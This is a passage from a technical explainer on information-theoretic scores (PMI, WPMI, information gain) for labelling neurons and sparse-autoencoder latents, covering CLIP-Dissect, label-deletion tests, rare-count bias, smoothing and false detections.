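and the products behind p(t) change in the same way. The other settings are λ = 1 and a = 10. The main effect is to limit the damage from an odd image. If a label has a probability of one in a million for one image, that image costs the label 19.9 bits under WPMI. Under SoftWPMI it costs 9.0 bits if it is the top image, and 5.1 if it is the hundredth.

#### What the formula assumes

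The softmax makes the probabilities of all labels sum to 1. If the list contains both "dog" and "puppy", they share the probability for a picture of a puppy, so p(t|x) is not the probability that picture x shows concept t.

Multiplying the probabilities treats the images as independent pieces of evidence. A label that is twice as likely as its rival for each of 28 images ends up about 268 million (2²⁸) times as likely. If many of the images are near copies, the method counts the same evidence repeatedly, as adding the weights of evidence for doses and medicines did.

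Averaging over the layer makes a neuron's score depend on the other neurons. Suppose a layer has 2,048 neurons, and "stripes" fits the top images of one neuron and of almost no others. Then p(t) is that neuron's own product divided by 2,048. With λ = 1, the subtraction leaves log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, whatever the size of the product. If 64 neurons fit "stripes" equally well, each scores log₂(2,048/64) = 5 bits, although nothing about the first neuron has changed. Even a poor label can score 11 bits if it fits all the other neurons far worse.

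The score is still related to label quality in practice. Oikarinen and Weng chose a cut-off so that labels scoring above it had an average human rating of 0.75 out of 1. Labels below it averaged 0.53.

#### How λ changes the winner

The running example shows how much depends on λ. Let Y now mean that a certain latent is active, with the same counts as before. Let P(label|examples) be the share of active documents that have the concept, which is 0.5 for medicines, 0.008 for antidotes and 0.001 for snake venom. The labels' own probabilities are 0.2, 0.001 and 0.0001.

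| λ | Medicine | Antidote | Snake venom | Winning label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | −6.97 | −9.97 | medicine |
| 0.2 | −0.54 | −4.97 | −7.31 | medicine |
| 0.6 | 0.39 | −0.99 | −1.99 | medicine |
| 0.85 | 0.97 | 1.51 | 1.33 | antidote |
| 1 | 1.32 | 3.00 | 3.32 | snake venom |

Medicine is the winning label when λ is below 0.78, antidote when it is between 0.78 and 0.90, and snake venom when it is above 0.90. The counts don't determine λ, so a researcher who reports only the winning label leaves out a choice that may have decided it.

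#### Accuracy by images and labels

Oikarinen and Weng tested the method on the last layer of ResNet-50, an image classifier, where each of the 1,000 neurons stands for a known class. With the class names as the list of labels, the share of neurons that received exactly the right name depended heavily on the probing images:

| Probing images | WPMI | SoftWPMI |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, small pictures of 100 kinds of thing | 23.8% | 46.2% |
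| Broden, a collection made for labelling neurons | 47.1% | 70.5% |
| ImageNet validation images, similar to the training data | 87.0% | 95.0% |
| ImageNet and Broden together | 86.9% | 95.4% |

A simpler similarity function, based on the order in which a label ranks the images, scored higher than WPMI and lower than SoftWPMI on all four sets. WPMI's settings were the ones that worked best on the last layer of this network, so its results elsewhere may be worse.

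The list of candidate labels mattered at least as much. SoftWPMI's average score, where 1 means that the chosen label has the same meaning as the class name, was 0.42 with a list of 3,000 common words, 0.47 with 10,000 and 0.53 with 20,000. It reached 0.97 when the list contained the class names themselves, but no such list of right answers exists for an unexplained neuron in the middle of a network.

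CLIP-Dissect can find the right label even when no probing image shows the concept. CIFAR-100 contains no dogs or birds, but using its images, CLIP-Dissect correctly named 46 of 118 neurons for dog breeds and 22 of 59 for bird species. It identified two heron neurons from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. Presumably these pictures resemble herons slightly more than other neurons' top images do, and subtracting log p(t) makes this small difference easier to detect. A score based on counting heron images would have been zero or undefined.

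For hidden neurons, two evaluators compared the labels with each neuron's ten most activating images and gave an average rating of 0.655 out of 1. Some labels named an associated object instead of the pattern, such as "zebra" for a neuron that probably detects stripes. Even good labels for objects and scenes often didn't fit images outside the most activating 0.1%.

Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (*CoSy*, 2024) compared CLIP-Dissect with MILAN by giving each label to an image generator and checking whether the neuron responded more to the generated images than to ordinary ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, CLIP-Dissect's average scores on six networks ranged from 0.78 to 0.95, and MILAN's from 0.44 to 0.65. The test may be somewhat unfair to MILAN, because a label such as "white areas" is hard to turn into a picture.

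Researchers have since applied the same correction to language models. One way to label a sparse autoencoder's latent is to list the words whose output vectors best match the latent's direction. According to *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), frequent words often have long vectors, so they match many latents without describing any in particular. A newer method therefore selects words by their mutual information with the latent.

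### Deleting and adding labels

Researchers use many different scores, so they need a way to test them. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores by damaging correct labels and checking whether each score fell. The missing labels test removes the concept label from a random half of the inputs that have it, which imitates a description that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a neuron that responds to all cats. The extra labels test adds the label to random inputs until twice as many have it, which imitates a description that is too broad.

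They ran both tests on eight sets of units from vision and language models, and on simulated units that matched a concept perfectly. A score passed if it fell noticeably for more than 90% of units in every test. The table gives the share of real units for which some of the scores fell:

| Score | Labels deleted | Labels added | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(concept given active) | 98.7% | 0% | fails |
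| P(active given concept) | 45.7% | 99.8% | fails |
| accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | fails |
| WPMI | 95.9% | 58.8% | depends on settings |
| correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | passes |
| cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | passes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | passes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | passes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | passes |

Correlation measures how closely the activation and the concept rise and fall together, and cosine similarity is the same calculation without first subtracting the averages. IoU, or intersection over union, is the number of inputs with both the concept and an active unit, divided by the number with either. F1 is the harmonic mean of the probability that the concept is present when the unit is active and the probability that the unit is active when the concept is present. AUPRC summarises the trade-off between those two probabilities as the cut-off for the concept varies.

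In the paper, "recall" means P(concept given active) and "precision" means P(active given concept), the reverse of their usual meanings for a unit treated as a concept detector.

Kopf and colleagues compared MILAN with CLIP-Dissect using one of the scores that fail the missing labels test. This score favours narrow labels, which is another reason to be cautious about MILAN's poor result.

#### The same tests on PMI and its relatives

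The 18 scores do not include PMI, NPMI, the weight of evidence or information gain, but the tests are easy to apply to these measures by hand. Suppose a latent is active on exactly the 1,000 documents out of 10,000 that have some concept. Deleting half of the concept labels leaves 500, all on active documents. Adding 1,000 wrong labels to the original set instead gives 2,000, half of them on inactive documents.

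| Score | Correct labels | Half deleted | As many wrong ones added |
|---|---|---|---|
| log P(concept given active) | 0 | −1.00 | 0 |
| WPMI with λ = 0.6 | 1.99 | 1.59 | 1.39 |
| PMI | 3.32 | 3.32 | 2.32 |
| weight of evidence | infinite | infinite | 3.17 |
| NPMI | 1 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| information gain | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.27 |

PMI and the weight of evidence don't distinguish a correct label from a fragment of it, and plain likelihood doesn't distinguish a correct label from one that is too broad. In this example, deleting half of the labels changes WPMI by λ − 1 bits, and doubling them changes it by −λ bits. Any λ between 0 and 1 therefore lowers the score in both cases, but if λ is close to 0 or 1, one of the drops is very small.

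The version of WPMI that Oikarinen and colleagues tested sums a logarithm for each active input. An active input without the label contributes the logarithm of zero, or of a small number used in its place, so deleting labels lowers the score at any λ. The score's sensitivity to added labels still depends on λ. The 58.8% in the table averages very different results. The score fell for at least 99.7% of units in three of the eight sets, for 92% and 79% in two others, and for none in the remaining three. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute the failures to values of λ that were too small, and advise against WPMI because a good value is hard to find in practice.

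These results don't apply exactly to CLIP-Dissect, because the tested version estimates the label's own probability by averaging over the probing inputs, while CLIP-Dissect averages over the other neurons in the layer.

### Units with a known function

Passing both tests is a minimum requirement. Oikarinen and colleagues also tested how well each measure ranks labels for units with a known function. The average scores were 0.88 for correlation, 0.87 for cosine similarity, 0.84 for AUPRC, 0.81 for both F1 and IoU, and 0.80 for WPMI. WPMI did worse when the labels included broad categories. On an image classifier with 1,000 classes, WPMI and correlation both scored above 0.99. Adding 400 broader categories lowered correlation's score to 0.94 and WPMI's to 0.76. P(concept given active) fell to 0.08, because a broader category contains everything that activates a neuron for one of its members.

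Cosine similarity has a flaw that neither test detects. In one set-up, adding 1 to every activation reduced the cosine similarity to less than 0.05, although such a shift doesn't change what a neuron responds to. Correlation stayed the same because it subtracts the average first. That makes correlation the safest of these scores, at least for the kinds of units in the comparison. Most of those units were in the last layer of a network, and hidden neurons may behave differently.

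### Why rarity breaks most scores

Most of the failures come from concepts that few inputs have. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 documents have a concept, and a latent is active on exactly those. Wrongly labeling 1,000 other documents as having the concept lowers accuracy, the share of documents on which the label and the latent agree, from 100% to 90%. If only 10 documents have the concept, 10 wrong labels lower accuracy to just 99.9%, because nearly all documents still have neither the label nor an active latent. IoU ignores those documents and falls from 1 to 0.5 in both cases. NPMI falls by 0.30 in the first case and by 0.10 in the second, so it also becomes less sensitive to errors as concepts get rarer, though much more slowly than accuracy.

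In the experiments, more scores passed when the data was a set of bird pictures in which every concept applied to at least 5% of the images. This gives little reassurance about using the scores on sparse autoencoders, whose training encourages latents to be active rarely.

#### Top-and-random sampling

Correlation passes the tests only if the sample is representative. Having people or a large model label every input is expensive, so some researchers take half of their sample from the inputs that activate a unit most and the other half at random. Bricken and colleagues used such samples to score descriptions of their latents. Oikarinen and colleagues computed correlation from 25 top inputs and 25 random ones, and found that it fell, as it should, for only 60.3% of real units when they added wrong labels.

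The top inputs all have the concept, so they can't distinguish a correct label from one that is too broad. Only the random half can reveal wrong labels, and it is too small to do so reliably for rare concepts. If one input in 1,000 has a wrong label, a random sample of 25 contains such an input only about 2.5% of the time. Otherwise, the correct label and the broad one receive the same score. The simulations closely matched this calculation, with the score falling in 2.7% of trials for a concept found in one input in 1,000 and in 92.8% for a concept found in one in ten.

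Sampling extra inputs that strongly activate a neuron does no harm if the calculation corrects for it. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) favours inputs that have a high activation and for which a cheap image-and-text model predicts the concept. A uniform sample often contains no example of a rare concept, which leaves nothing to correlate. To correct for the uneven sampling, the method weights each input by its probability under uniform sampling divided by its probability under the sampling used, so an input that was ten times more likely to be sampled counts a tenth as much. The method needed about 30 times fewer labelled inputs for the same accuracy. Labelling the whole dataset for one neuron and one description would have cost about $600.

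They used this method and a better way of combining crowd workers' answers to compare popular ways of labelling neurons in two vision models. Linear Explanations, which describes a neuron by a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat, performed best. It outperformed recent methods in which a language model writes the description.

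## Rare concepts: small counts and false detections

Researchers often warn that PMI is biased towards rare events. Levy, Goldberg and Dagan (2015), in *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings*, note that a rare word that occurs once near another word will often have a high PMI with it. Jungmaier, Kassner and Roth (2020), in *Dirichlet-Smoothed Word Embeddings for Low-Resource Settings*, add that such a co-occurrence is more likely to be due to chance than one between common words.

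The warning is sound, even though the logarithm of a ratio from a small sample is generally slightly too low on average. The high scores come from discarding zero counts, from the higher maximum score that rare concepts can reach, and from picking the best of many noisy scores. Each of these causes needs a different remedy.

### Why the logarithm is not to blame

Suppose a concept appears in ten documents and is unrelated to the chatbot's advice to see a doctor. Each document has a 10% chance of leading to the advice, so the true PMI is 0. The estimated ratio is the number of these ten documents that led to the advice.

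| Documents with the advice | Chance | Estimated PMI (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.9% | minus infinity |
| 1 | 38.7% | 0 |
| 2 | 19.4% | 1.00 |
| 3 | 5.7% | 1.58 |
| 4 or more | 1.3% | 2.00 or more |

The ratio is correct on average, with a mean of exactly 1, but the mean PMI is minus infinity because the joint count can be zero, as in the first row. With 100 documents instead of ten, a zero count is very rare, and the PMI averages about 0.07 bits below its true value. It is still too low because the logarithm flattens as the ratio grows, so an overestimate adds less than an equal underestimate subtracts. Errors in the two base rates raise the average PMI, but their effect is usually smaller because the joint count is the smallest of the three counts.

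If the researcher lists only concepts that occurred with the advice at least once, the mean PMI in this example turns positive, at 0.48 bits. Setting all negative scores to 0, as many studies of word associations do, gives a mean of 0.31 bits. Some studies set only the infinite scores to 0. Jungmaier and colleagues point out that this is inconsistent, because a pair that never occurred together then outranks a pair that occurred together less often than chance predicts.

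The higher ceiling for rare concepts has nothing to do with sampling, and would remain with perfect counts.

### The best of many noisy scores

The problem is worst when a researcher searches over many concepts. Suppose the researcher tests 5,000 concepts that each appear in a single document and are all unrelated to the advice. About 500 of those documents will lead to the advice by chance, so their concepts will each score 3.32 bits, more than antidotes (B) at 3.00. The other 4,500 will score minus infinity and drop off the list. Snake venom (C) would be indistinguishable from the 500 that remain.

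More documents per concept reduce the problem, but not evenly:

| Documents per unrelated concept | Expected number, of 5,000, that score above A | Expected number that match or beat B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 |
| 2 | 950 | 50 |
| 5 | 410 | 2 |
| 10 | 350 | 0.002 |
| 100 | 0.02 | practically 0 |

B's score is therefore hard to attribute to luck, even though it is based on ten documents. A's score of 1.32 bits could plausibly be luck if the concept appeared in only ten documents, but medicines appear in 2,000, so A's score is hard to attribute to luck too.

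Confidence intervals make the same distinction. The exact 95% interval for a rate of 8 out of 10 runs from 44% to 97%. At the lower end, 8 or more successes would have a probability of only 2.5%, and at the upper end, 8 or fewer would. Dividing by the base rate and taking logarithms gives these intervals for PMI:

| Concept | PMI (bits) | 95% interval (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| A (medicine) | 1.32 | 1.2 to 1.4 |
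| B (antidote) | 3.00 | 2.2 to 3.3 |
| C (snake venom) | 3.32 | −2.0 to 3.3 |

B's interval is wide but lies entirely above A's. C's ranges from a strong negative association to a strong positive one. These intervals apply to concepts the researcher chose in advance. The highest score in a search of 5,000 concepts is probably due partly to luck, and an ordinary interval doesn't account for that.

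The same selection happens when someone picks the best-matching latent for a concept. Klotz and colleagues measured this effect by running their matching procedure on an untrained sparse autoencoder with random weights. Its matching scores rose steadily as the number of latents grew from 128 to 4,096, on both image datasets and with both vision models. They therefore correct a trained autoencoder's score by subtracting the score of a random one of the same size. After the subtraction, two of the four designs they tested on one model's representations of bird images did best with only 256 or 512 latents. The subtraction corrects an average over many concepts, so any single match may still be due to chance.

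A simple check is to pick the top concepts using half of the documents and score them on the other half, so that chance patterns in the first half don't inflate the scores. This works for the concept of medicines and might work for antidotes, but a concept that appears in only one document will be missing from one of the halves.

### The upward bias of information gain

Information gain, unlike PMI, is biased upward when estimated from observed frequencies. It cannot be negative, so if the true value is zero, nearly any sampling error makes the estimate positive.

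The size of the bias follows from a bias in entropy, which *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) derives. Let p be the true probability of each of K categories and p̂ its observed frequency among N inputs. With natural logarithms, the plug-in estimate of entropy splits into two parts:

−Σ p̂ ln p̂ = −Σ p̂ ln p − Σ p̂ ln(p̂/p)

The first part equals the true entropy on average, because each observed frequency equals the true probability on average. The sum subtracted from it is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative, so the estimate is too low on average. For small errors, this divergence is close to ½ Σ (p̂ − p)²/p. The average of (p̂ − p)² is p(1 − p)/N, so the average divergence is about ½ Σ (1 − p)/N, or (K − 1)/(2N).

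Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, applies this result to a table with r rows and k columns. Mutual information is the entropy of the rows plus the entropy of the columns minus the entropy of the cells, so the biases combine as

−(r − 1)/(2N) − (k − 1)/(2N) + (rk − 1)/(2N) = (r − 1)(k − 1)/(2N)

Dividing by ln 2, which is about 0.693, converts this to bits. For a yes-or-no concept and 10,000 documents, the bias is 0.00007 bits, negligible next to A's information gain of 0.037. If the researcher instead sorts the documents into 1,000 topics, the bias is 999/(20,000 × 0.693), or about 0.07 bits. A topic list unrelated to the advice would then appear to carry about twice as much information as medicines do.

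The Miller–Madow correction subtracts the expected bias from the estimate. Bâ illustrates the correction with car insurance, where a driver's age class carries only 0.0097 nats of information about the severity of claims (a nat is 1.44 bits). With 100 records, the bias is 0.03 nats, three times the true value. Bâ calls the bias negligible from 500 records onwards, but the formula still gives a bias of 0.006 nats at that size, which is not negligible for an effect this small because it is more than half of the true value.

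#### Where the correction fails

The formula assumes that most cells contain several inputs. The table below shows what happens as the researcher sorts the same 10,000 documents into more and more equal-sized topics. All the topics are unrelated to the advice, so the true information gain is zero in every row.

| Topics | Documents per topic | Average plug-in estimate (bits) | Correction (bits) | Corrected estimate (bits) |
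|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.084 | 0.072 | 0.012 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 0.289 | 0.361 | −0.072 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.469 | 0.721 | −0.252 |

In the last row, each document has its own topic, so the topic determines the outcome and the estimate equals the full entropy of the advice. The correction then overshoots, giving an impossible negative value.

Real networks produce the same failure. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) estimates how much the pattern of active and inactive neurons reveals about an input's class. Wide networks have so many possible patterns that almost every input gets its own. With fewer than 0.05 distinct patterns per input, the Miller–Madow correction averaged 0.11 bits, less than the variation between training runs. Above 0.3, it averaged 3.7 bits and pushed some estimates as low as −3.2 bits.

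Three other, more elaborate corrections kept the estimate positive but were no more useful. With more than 0.9 distinct patterns per input, all three gave estimates within 0.07 bits of the maximum, whatever the network had learned. The raw estimate also varied least between training runs where its bias was greatest, so consistent results across runs don't show that the estimate is accurate. The paper recommends reporting the number of distinct patterns per input alongside the estimate.

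Collecting more data helps only if the number of categories grows more slowly than the data. *Does Dirichlet Prior Smoothing Solve the Shannon Entropy Estimation Problem?* (2015) cites a result that if the number of categories grows in proportion to the data, the worst-case error of both the plug-in and the Miller–Madow entropy estimates stays above zero. A researcher who adds a new concept for every few new documents may therefore never get an accurate estimate.

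### Minimum counts and significance tests

The crudest remedy is a minimum count, such as Church and Hanks's rule of more than five joint occurrences or Knauer and colleagues' rule of at least 100 cases. In the running example, a minimum of ten documents removes snake venom and every other concept seen only once. It keeps antidotes, but the table of unrelated concepts shows that many of them could still score above A by chance. A minimum of 100 removes nearly all of these chance results, but it also removes antidotes.

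A significance test estimates how often chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme as the one observed. The likelihood-ratio test uses the information gain for this. If the concept and the outcome are independent, 2N times the estimated information gain in nats approximately follows a chi-square distribution. For a two-by-two table, this statistic exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. It averages about 1, so the estimated gain is biased upward by about 1/(2N) nats. Bâ notes that subtracting this bias from the estimate doesn't change the test's result if the threshold is lowered by the same amount.

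| Concept | Test statistic | PMI (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| A (medicine) | 512 | 1.32 |
| B (antidote) | 27 | 3.00 |
| C (snake venom) | 4.6 | 3.32 |

C passes the test but should not. The statistic corresponds to a chance of about 3%, but any single document has a 10% chance of leading to the advice. The chi-square approximation is inaccurate when the expected count is as low as 0.1, so rare concepts need an exact calculation. For B, the exact chance of 8 or more successes in ten is about 4 in 10 million.

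Unlike PMI, the test statistic also grows with the amount of evidence. A's statistic is 19 times B's because there is far more evidence about medicines, not because the association is stronger. Ranking concepts by the statistic gives the same order as ranking them by information gain, which favours common concepts. It is safer to use the test to decide which concepts to keep, and then to rank those by the measure that suits the question.

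With 5,000 concepts, a 5% threshold would let through roughly 250 unrelated ones if the test is accurate. The simplest correction for multiple comparisons divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.00001. B passes this stricter threshold easily. A concept whose documents all led to the advice would need at least five documents to pass, since 0.1⁵ is 0.00001, so the correction also justifies a minimum count. Larger searches require stronger evidence. Among the 1.9 billion pairs of latents that Jiang and colleagues considered, chance would produce about 700 results as extreme as B's if every pair had the same totals as antidotes and the advice.

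### Formulas that lower rare scores

Other remedies change the score itself. Jungmaier and colleagues give the full form of the discount that Patrick Pantel and Dekang Lin proposed in 2002. If j is the number of joint occurrences and n the count of the rarer event, it multiplies PMI by

j/(j + 1) × n/(n + 1)

Mohammad and Hirst's version has only the second factor, which leaves C in second place. Adding the first factor halves C's score again and moves it below A.

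Levy and colleagues describe context-distribution smoothing, which they took from the word-embedding program word2vec. It raises each word's count to a power α, usually 0.75, before converting counts to probabilities. This lowers the PMI of rare words by increasing their probability in the denominator. If the same method is applied to concepts, a concept 200 times rarer than another loses (1 − α) log₂ 200 bits relative to it, or 1.91 bits when α is 0.75. B is 200 times rarer than A, and this loss is enough to put A first. At α = 0.8, B would still be ahead.

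Levy and colleagues found that this smoothing improved results by more than three points per task on average. But they tested it on word similarity and analogy tasks, so their results don't show that 0.75 is right for antidotes.

Dirichlet smoothing adds a small number λ to every cell of the table. *From Frequency to Meaning* (2010) notes that this pushes PMI towards zero, most strongly when counts are small. This holds better for large tables of words than for a two-by-two table with an uneven outcome. Adding one document to each of the four cells pulls the rate of advice towards 50% rather than the base rate of 10%. A concept that appears in no documents would then have a rate of 1 in 2 and a PMI of 2.32 bits.

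Damani (2013), in *Improving Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI) by Incorporating Significant Co-occurrence*, objects that PMI ignores the amount of evidence, because multiplying every count by the same number leaves it unchanged. Damani's alternative, cPMI, adds a safety margin to the count expected by chance:

cPMI = log₂ ( joint count / (expected count + √(concept count) × √(−ln δ / 2)) )

The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which guarantees that the joint count exceeds the denominator by chance with probability at most δ. For B and δ = 0.05, the denominator is 1 + 3.87 = 4.87. The bound is very cautious here, since the actual probability of five or more successes in ten is 0.2%.

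| Score (bits) | A (medicine) | B (antidote) | C (snake venom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMI | 1.32 | 3.00 | 3.32 |
| PMI with Pantel and Lin's discount | 1.32 | 2.42 | 0.83 |
| context-distribution smoothing, α = 0.75, with A held at 1.32 | 1.32 | 1.09 | 0.58 |
| one document added to each cell | 1.32 | 2.90 | 2.73 |
| cPMI, δ = 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.72 | −0.40 |
| cPMI, δ = 0.5 | 1.14 | 1.48 | 0.54 |

All of these formulas move C out of first place, but they don't all rank A and B in the same order. With cPMI, the order of A and B depends on δ and on which event supplies the count under the square root. When δ is 0.05, using the advice's count instead of the concept's lowers B's score from 0.72 to −2.31 bits.

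Damani tested cPMI against human word associations in eight datasets. The version that counts documents instead of words agreed with people better than PMI did on seven datasets and equally well on the eighth. Document counts and the safety margin each helped only a little on their own, and most of the improvement came from using them together.

### How much to shrink

A more transparent method is to add imaginary documents that have the concept and are followed by the advice at the base rate. The PMI estimate then starts at zero and moves away as real documents accumulate. With 20 imaginary documents, two of them followed by the advice, B's rate becomes (8 + 2)/(10 + 20), or one third.

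| Imaginary documents | A (medicine) | B (antidote) | C (snake venom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.32 | 3.00 | 3.32 |
| 1 | 1.32 | 2.88 | 2.46 |
| 10 | 1.32 | 2.17 | 0.86 |
| 20 | 1.31 | 1.74 | 0.51 |
| 50 | 1.30 | 1.12 | 0.23 |

A single imaginary document is enough to put B above C, and A overtakes B between 37 and 38. We can't tell from the data whether 20 or 50 is correct, because the choice depends on how much we believe the rate of advice varies between concepts. A rate of 80% in ten documents should be shrunk a lot if most concepts have rates close to 10%, but only a little if rates of 80% are common.

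Cross-validation replaces some of this judgement by choosing the amount of smoothing that best predicts the outcome in documents held back from the estimate. *Measuring Praise and Criticism*, which uses PMI to decide whether words are positive or negative, recommends this for small collections because its accuracy there was quite sensitive to smoothing. Jungmaier and colleagues found a similar sensitivity when measuring word similarity. On two million words of text, a good λ improved the results by about 16%, while a λ of about 0.3 made them 27% worse. They advise choosing a smaller value when in doubt.

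That advice suits a task where too little smoothing does little harm, but in a search through thousands of concepts, it fills the top of the list with concepts that score high by chance. A researcher can report the range of smoothing settings over which a ranking holds. For example, "B ranks above A for up to 37 imaginary documents" is more informative than either score alone.

### An uneven correction for certainty

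Some smoothing is hidden in the details of a method. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, develop Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko's approach, known as prediction difference analysis, for images. They replace a patch of the image and measure the change in the log-odds of a class. To avoid infinite scores, they first apply a Laplace correction to each probability:

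p becomes (pN + 1) / (N + K)

Here N is the number of training examples and K the number of classes. The correction pulls p towards 1/K, which is 0.1% for the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset. With N = 1.28 million, its effect is very lopsided:

| Probability from the network | Log-odds before (bits) | Log-odds after (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | minus infinity | −20.3 |
| 0.01% | −13.3 | −13.3 |
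| 50% | 0 | 0.0 |
| 99.99% | 13.3 | 10.1 |
| 100% | infinity | 10.3 |

Suppose that replacing one patch lowers a class's probability from 99.99% to 50%, and replacing a patch in another image raises it from 0.01% to 50%. The two changes are symmetric, but the correction gives the first patch 10.1 bits of evidence for the class and the second 13.3 bits against it. With only two classes, the limits would be symmetric too.

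The formula also treats p as a frequency observed in N trials. Here p comes from a network's output, and Zintgraf and colleagues average ten samples to estimate it with the patch missing. The training set's size, 1.28 million examples, is therefore a poor measure of the score's precision. Anyone comparing strong evidence for and against a class should check whether either score is close to its limit.

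### False detections

All of this assumes the counts are correct. In practice, a classifier, a language model or a latent labels each document as having the concept or not, and some of the labels are wrong.

Suppose a detector finds 90% of the documents that have a concept and wrongly flags 1% of those that don't, and that its errors are unrelated to the advice. It flags nine of the ten antidote documents, and on average 7.2 of these led to the advice. It also flags about 100 of the 9,990 other documents, of which about ten led to the advice. The detector therefore labels 109 documents "antidote", and 15.7% of them led to the advice. This lowers B's estimated PMI from 3.00 to 0.65 bits.

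For medicines, the same detector flags 1,800 documents correctly and 80 wrongly. A's PMI falls only from 1.32 to 1.28 bits, so A now ranks above B.

The false positives do all of the damage. If the detector misses antidote documents at random, the ones it finds still have a rate of 80%. With v as the share of flagged documents that truly have the concept, the measured ratio is

v × (ratio with the concept) + (1 − v) × (ratio without it)

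For antidotes, v is only 8%, so the result is close to the ratio for documents without an antidote. For medicines, v is 96%. The next table keeps the detector's sensitivity at 90% and varies the false-positive rate:

| False-positive rate | A (medicine) | B (antidote) | C (snake venom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.32 | 3.00 | 3.32 |
| 0.01% | 1.32 | 2.87 | 2.40 |
| 0.1% | 1.32 | 2.11 | 0.80 |
| 1% | 1.28 | 0.65 | 0.11 |
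| 5% | 1.11 | 0.16 | 0.02 |

Measuring a concept that appears in one document in 1,000 requires a false-positive rate well below one in 1,000. Even a detector that is right 99% of the time can be useless for this purpose.

More data makes the problem harder to notice. With a million documents and the same rates, the 95% interval for B's PMI would run from 0.59 to 0.71 bits, which looks precise but is wrong by more than 2 bits. The same problem also lowers B's information gain from 0.0020 to 0.0003 bits.

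In principle, a researcher who knows the detector's error rates can calculate the true counts. But the detector flags 1.089% of documents and would flag 1% if none mentioned an antidote, so the correction depends on a difference of 0.089 percentage points. Measuring the false-positive rate to within 0.05 points would take about 150,000 labelled documents. It takes much less work to have people read the 109 flagged documents and keep the nine that mention an antidote. This restores the correct rate as long as the detector's misses are random.

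Errors that are related to the outcome can raise a score instead. If a rare concept has no connection to the advice, but its detector's 100 false positives all mention a medicine and a quarter of those documents led to the advice, the concept would get a PMI of about 1.2 bits. This is quite likely when a detector reacts to the general subject of a text. A second detector, such as the language model in Jiang and colleagues' relabelling check, helps only if it doesn't make the same mistakes.

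Klotz and colleagues found such errors in both latents and human labels. The latent that best matched "sports ball" was most active on four pictures related to tennis, one of which had no visible ball. For birds with orange upper parts, three of the four most activating pictures showed orange birds that lacked the label because the orange was on the underside. For striped breasts, one of the most activating pictures was clearly mislabelled, so the latent's score was lowered even though its detection was correct.

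### Concepts without a latent

A sparse autoencoder may also have no latent for a rare concept. In June 2026, Klotz and colleagues reported searching for a latent, or a combination of up to three, that matched "purple underparts", a property of very few birds in their dataset. None of the four pictures that most activated the match had purple underparts. They attribute this to rarity, since too few pictures show the concept for the autoencoder to learn a latent for it.

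This is a single example, and rarity may not be the whole explanation. The autoencoder had only 256 latents for the dataset's 312 annotated attributes, so it couldn't have given every attribute its own latent even if all were common. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) also starts from the view that ordinary sparse autoencoders represent rare concepts poorly, and proposes specialised ones for particular subject areas.

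The matching procedure will usually return a latent anyway, because some latent always fits best. If an autoencoder had a latent for medicines but none for antidotes, the medicine latent might well be the closest match. It would be active on 2,000 documents, and the researcher would report a PMI of 1.32 bits for antidotes instead of 3.00. Because the count is large, this score would have a narrow confidence interval and pass every test for small samples. Reading a random sample of the documents that activate the latent would expose the mistake, since only about one in 200 would mention an antidote.

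## Ratios estimated by trained models

Counting only works for events that happen more than once. Suppose the researcher studies the exact wording of the chatbot's replies instead of whether they advise seeing a doctor. Almost every document and reply is unique, so a document, its reply and the pair each have a count of 1, which gives a PMI of log₂ 10,000 = 13.3 bits whatever the texts contain. Continuous activations cause the same problem unless a cut-off makes them binary, because two inputs rarely produce exactly the same value.

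A trained model gives similar outputs for similar inputs, so it can estimate a probability for a pair it has never seen. MILAN's captioning model did this for descriptions of neurons. Other methods estimate the ratio without estimating each probability in it.

### Telling real pairs from shuffled ones

Write x for a document and y for a reply. The researcher collects real pairs, each a document with its own reply, and then shuffles the replies to make an equal number of pairs whose members are unrelated. Real pairs follow the joint distribution p(x,y), and shuffled pairs follow p(x)p(y). A classifier learns to tell them apart. By Bayes' rule, the correct probability that a pair is real is

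P(real|x,y) = p(x,y) / ( p(x,y) + p(x)p(y) )

Dividing this by the probability that the pair is shuffled gives the odds:

P(real|x,y) / P(shuffled|x,y) = p(x,y) / ( p(x)p(y) )

The classifier's odds that a pair is real rather than shuffled equal the probability ratio, so its log-odds equal the PMI. This is called the density-ratio trick. With k shuffled pairs for each real one, the odds are k times lower, so the researcher adds log₂ k to the log-odds.

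In the running example, 500 of the 10,000 real pairs combine a medicine (A) with the advice, compared with about 200 of the shuffled pairs. A classifier given only these two properties should assign such a pair a probability of 500/700, or 71%, of being real. The odds are 2.5 to 1, so the PMI is 1.32 bits, the same as before. For snake venom (C), nine shuffles out of ten contain no pair with both venom and the advice to compare with the one real pair. More shuffles would supply such pairs, but the score would still depend on a single document.

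The derivation also assumes that the classifier's probabilities are correct. If the correct probability is 99% and the classifier outputs 99.9%, its accuracy barely changes, but the estimated PMI is 3.3 bits too high.

### What distinguishes two datasets

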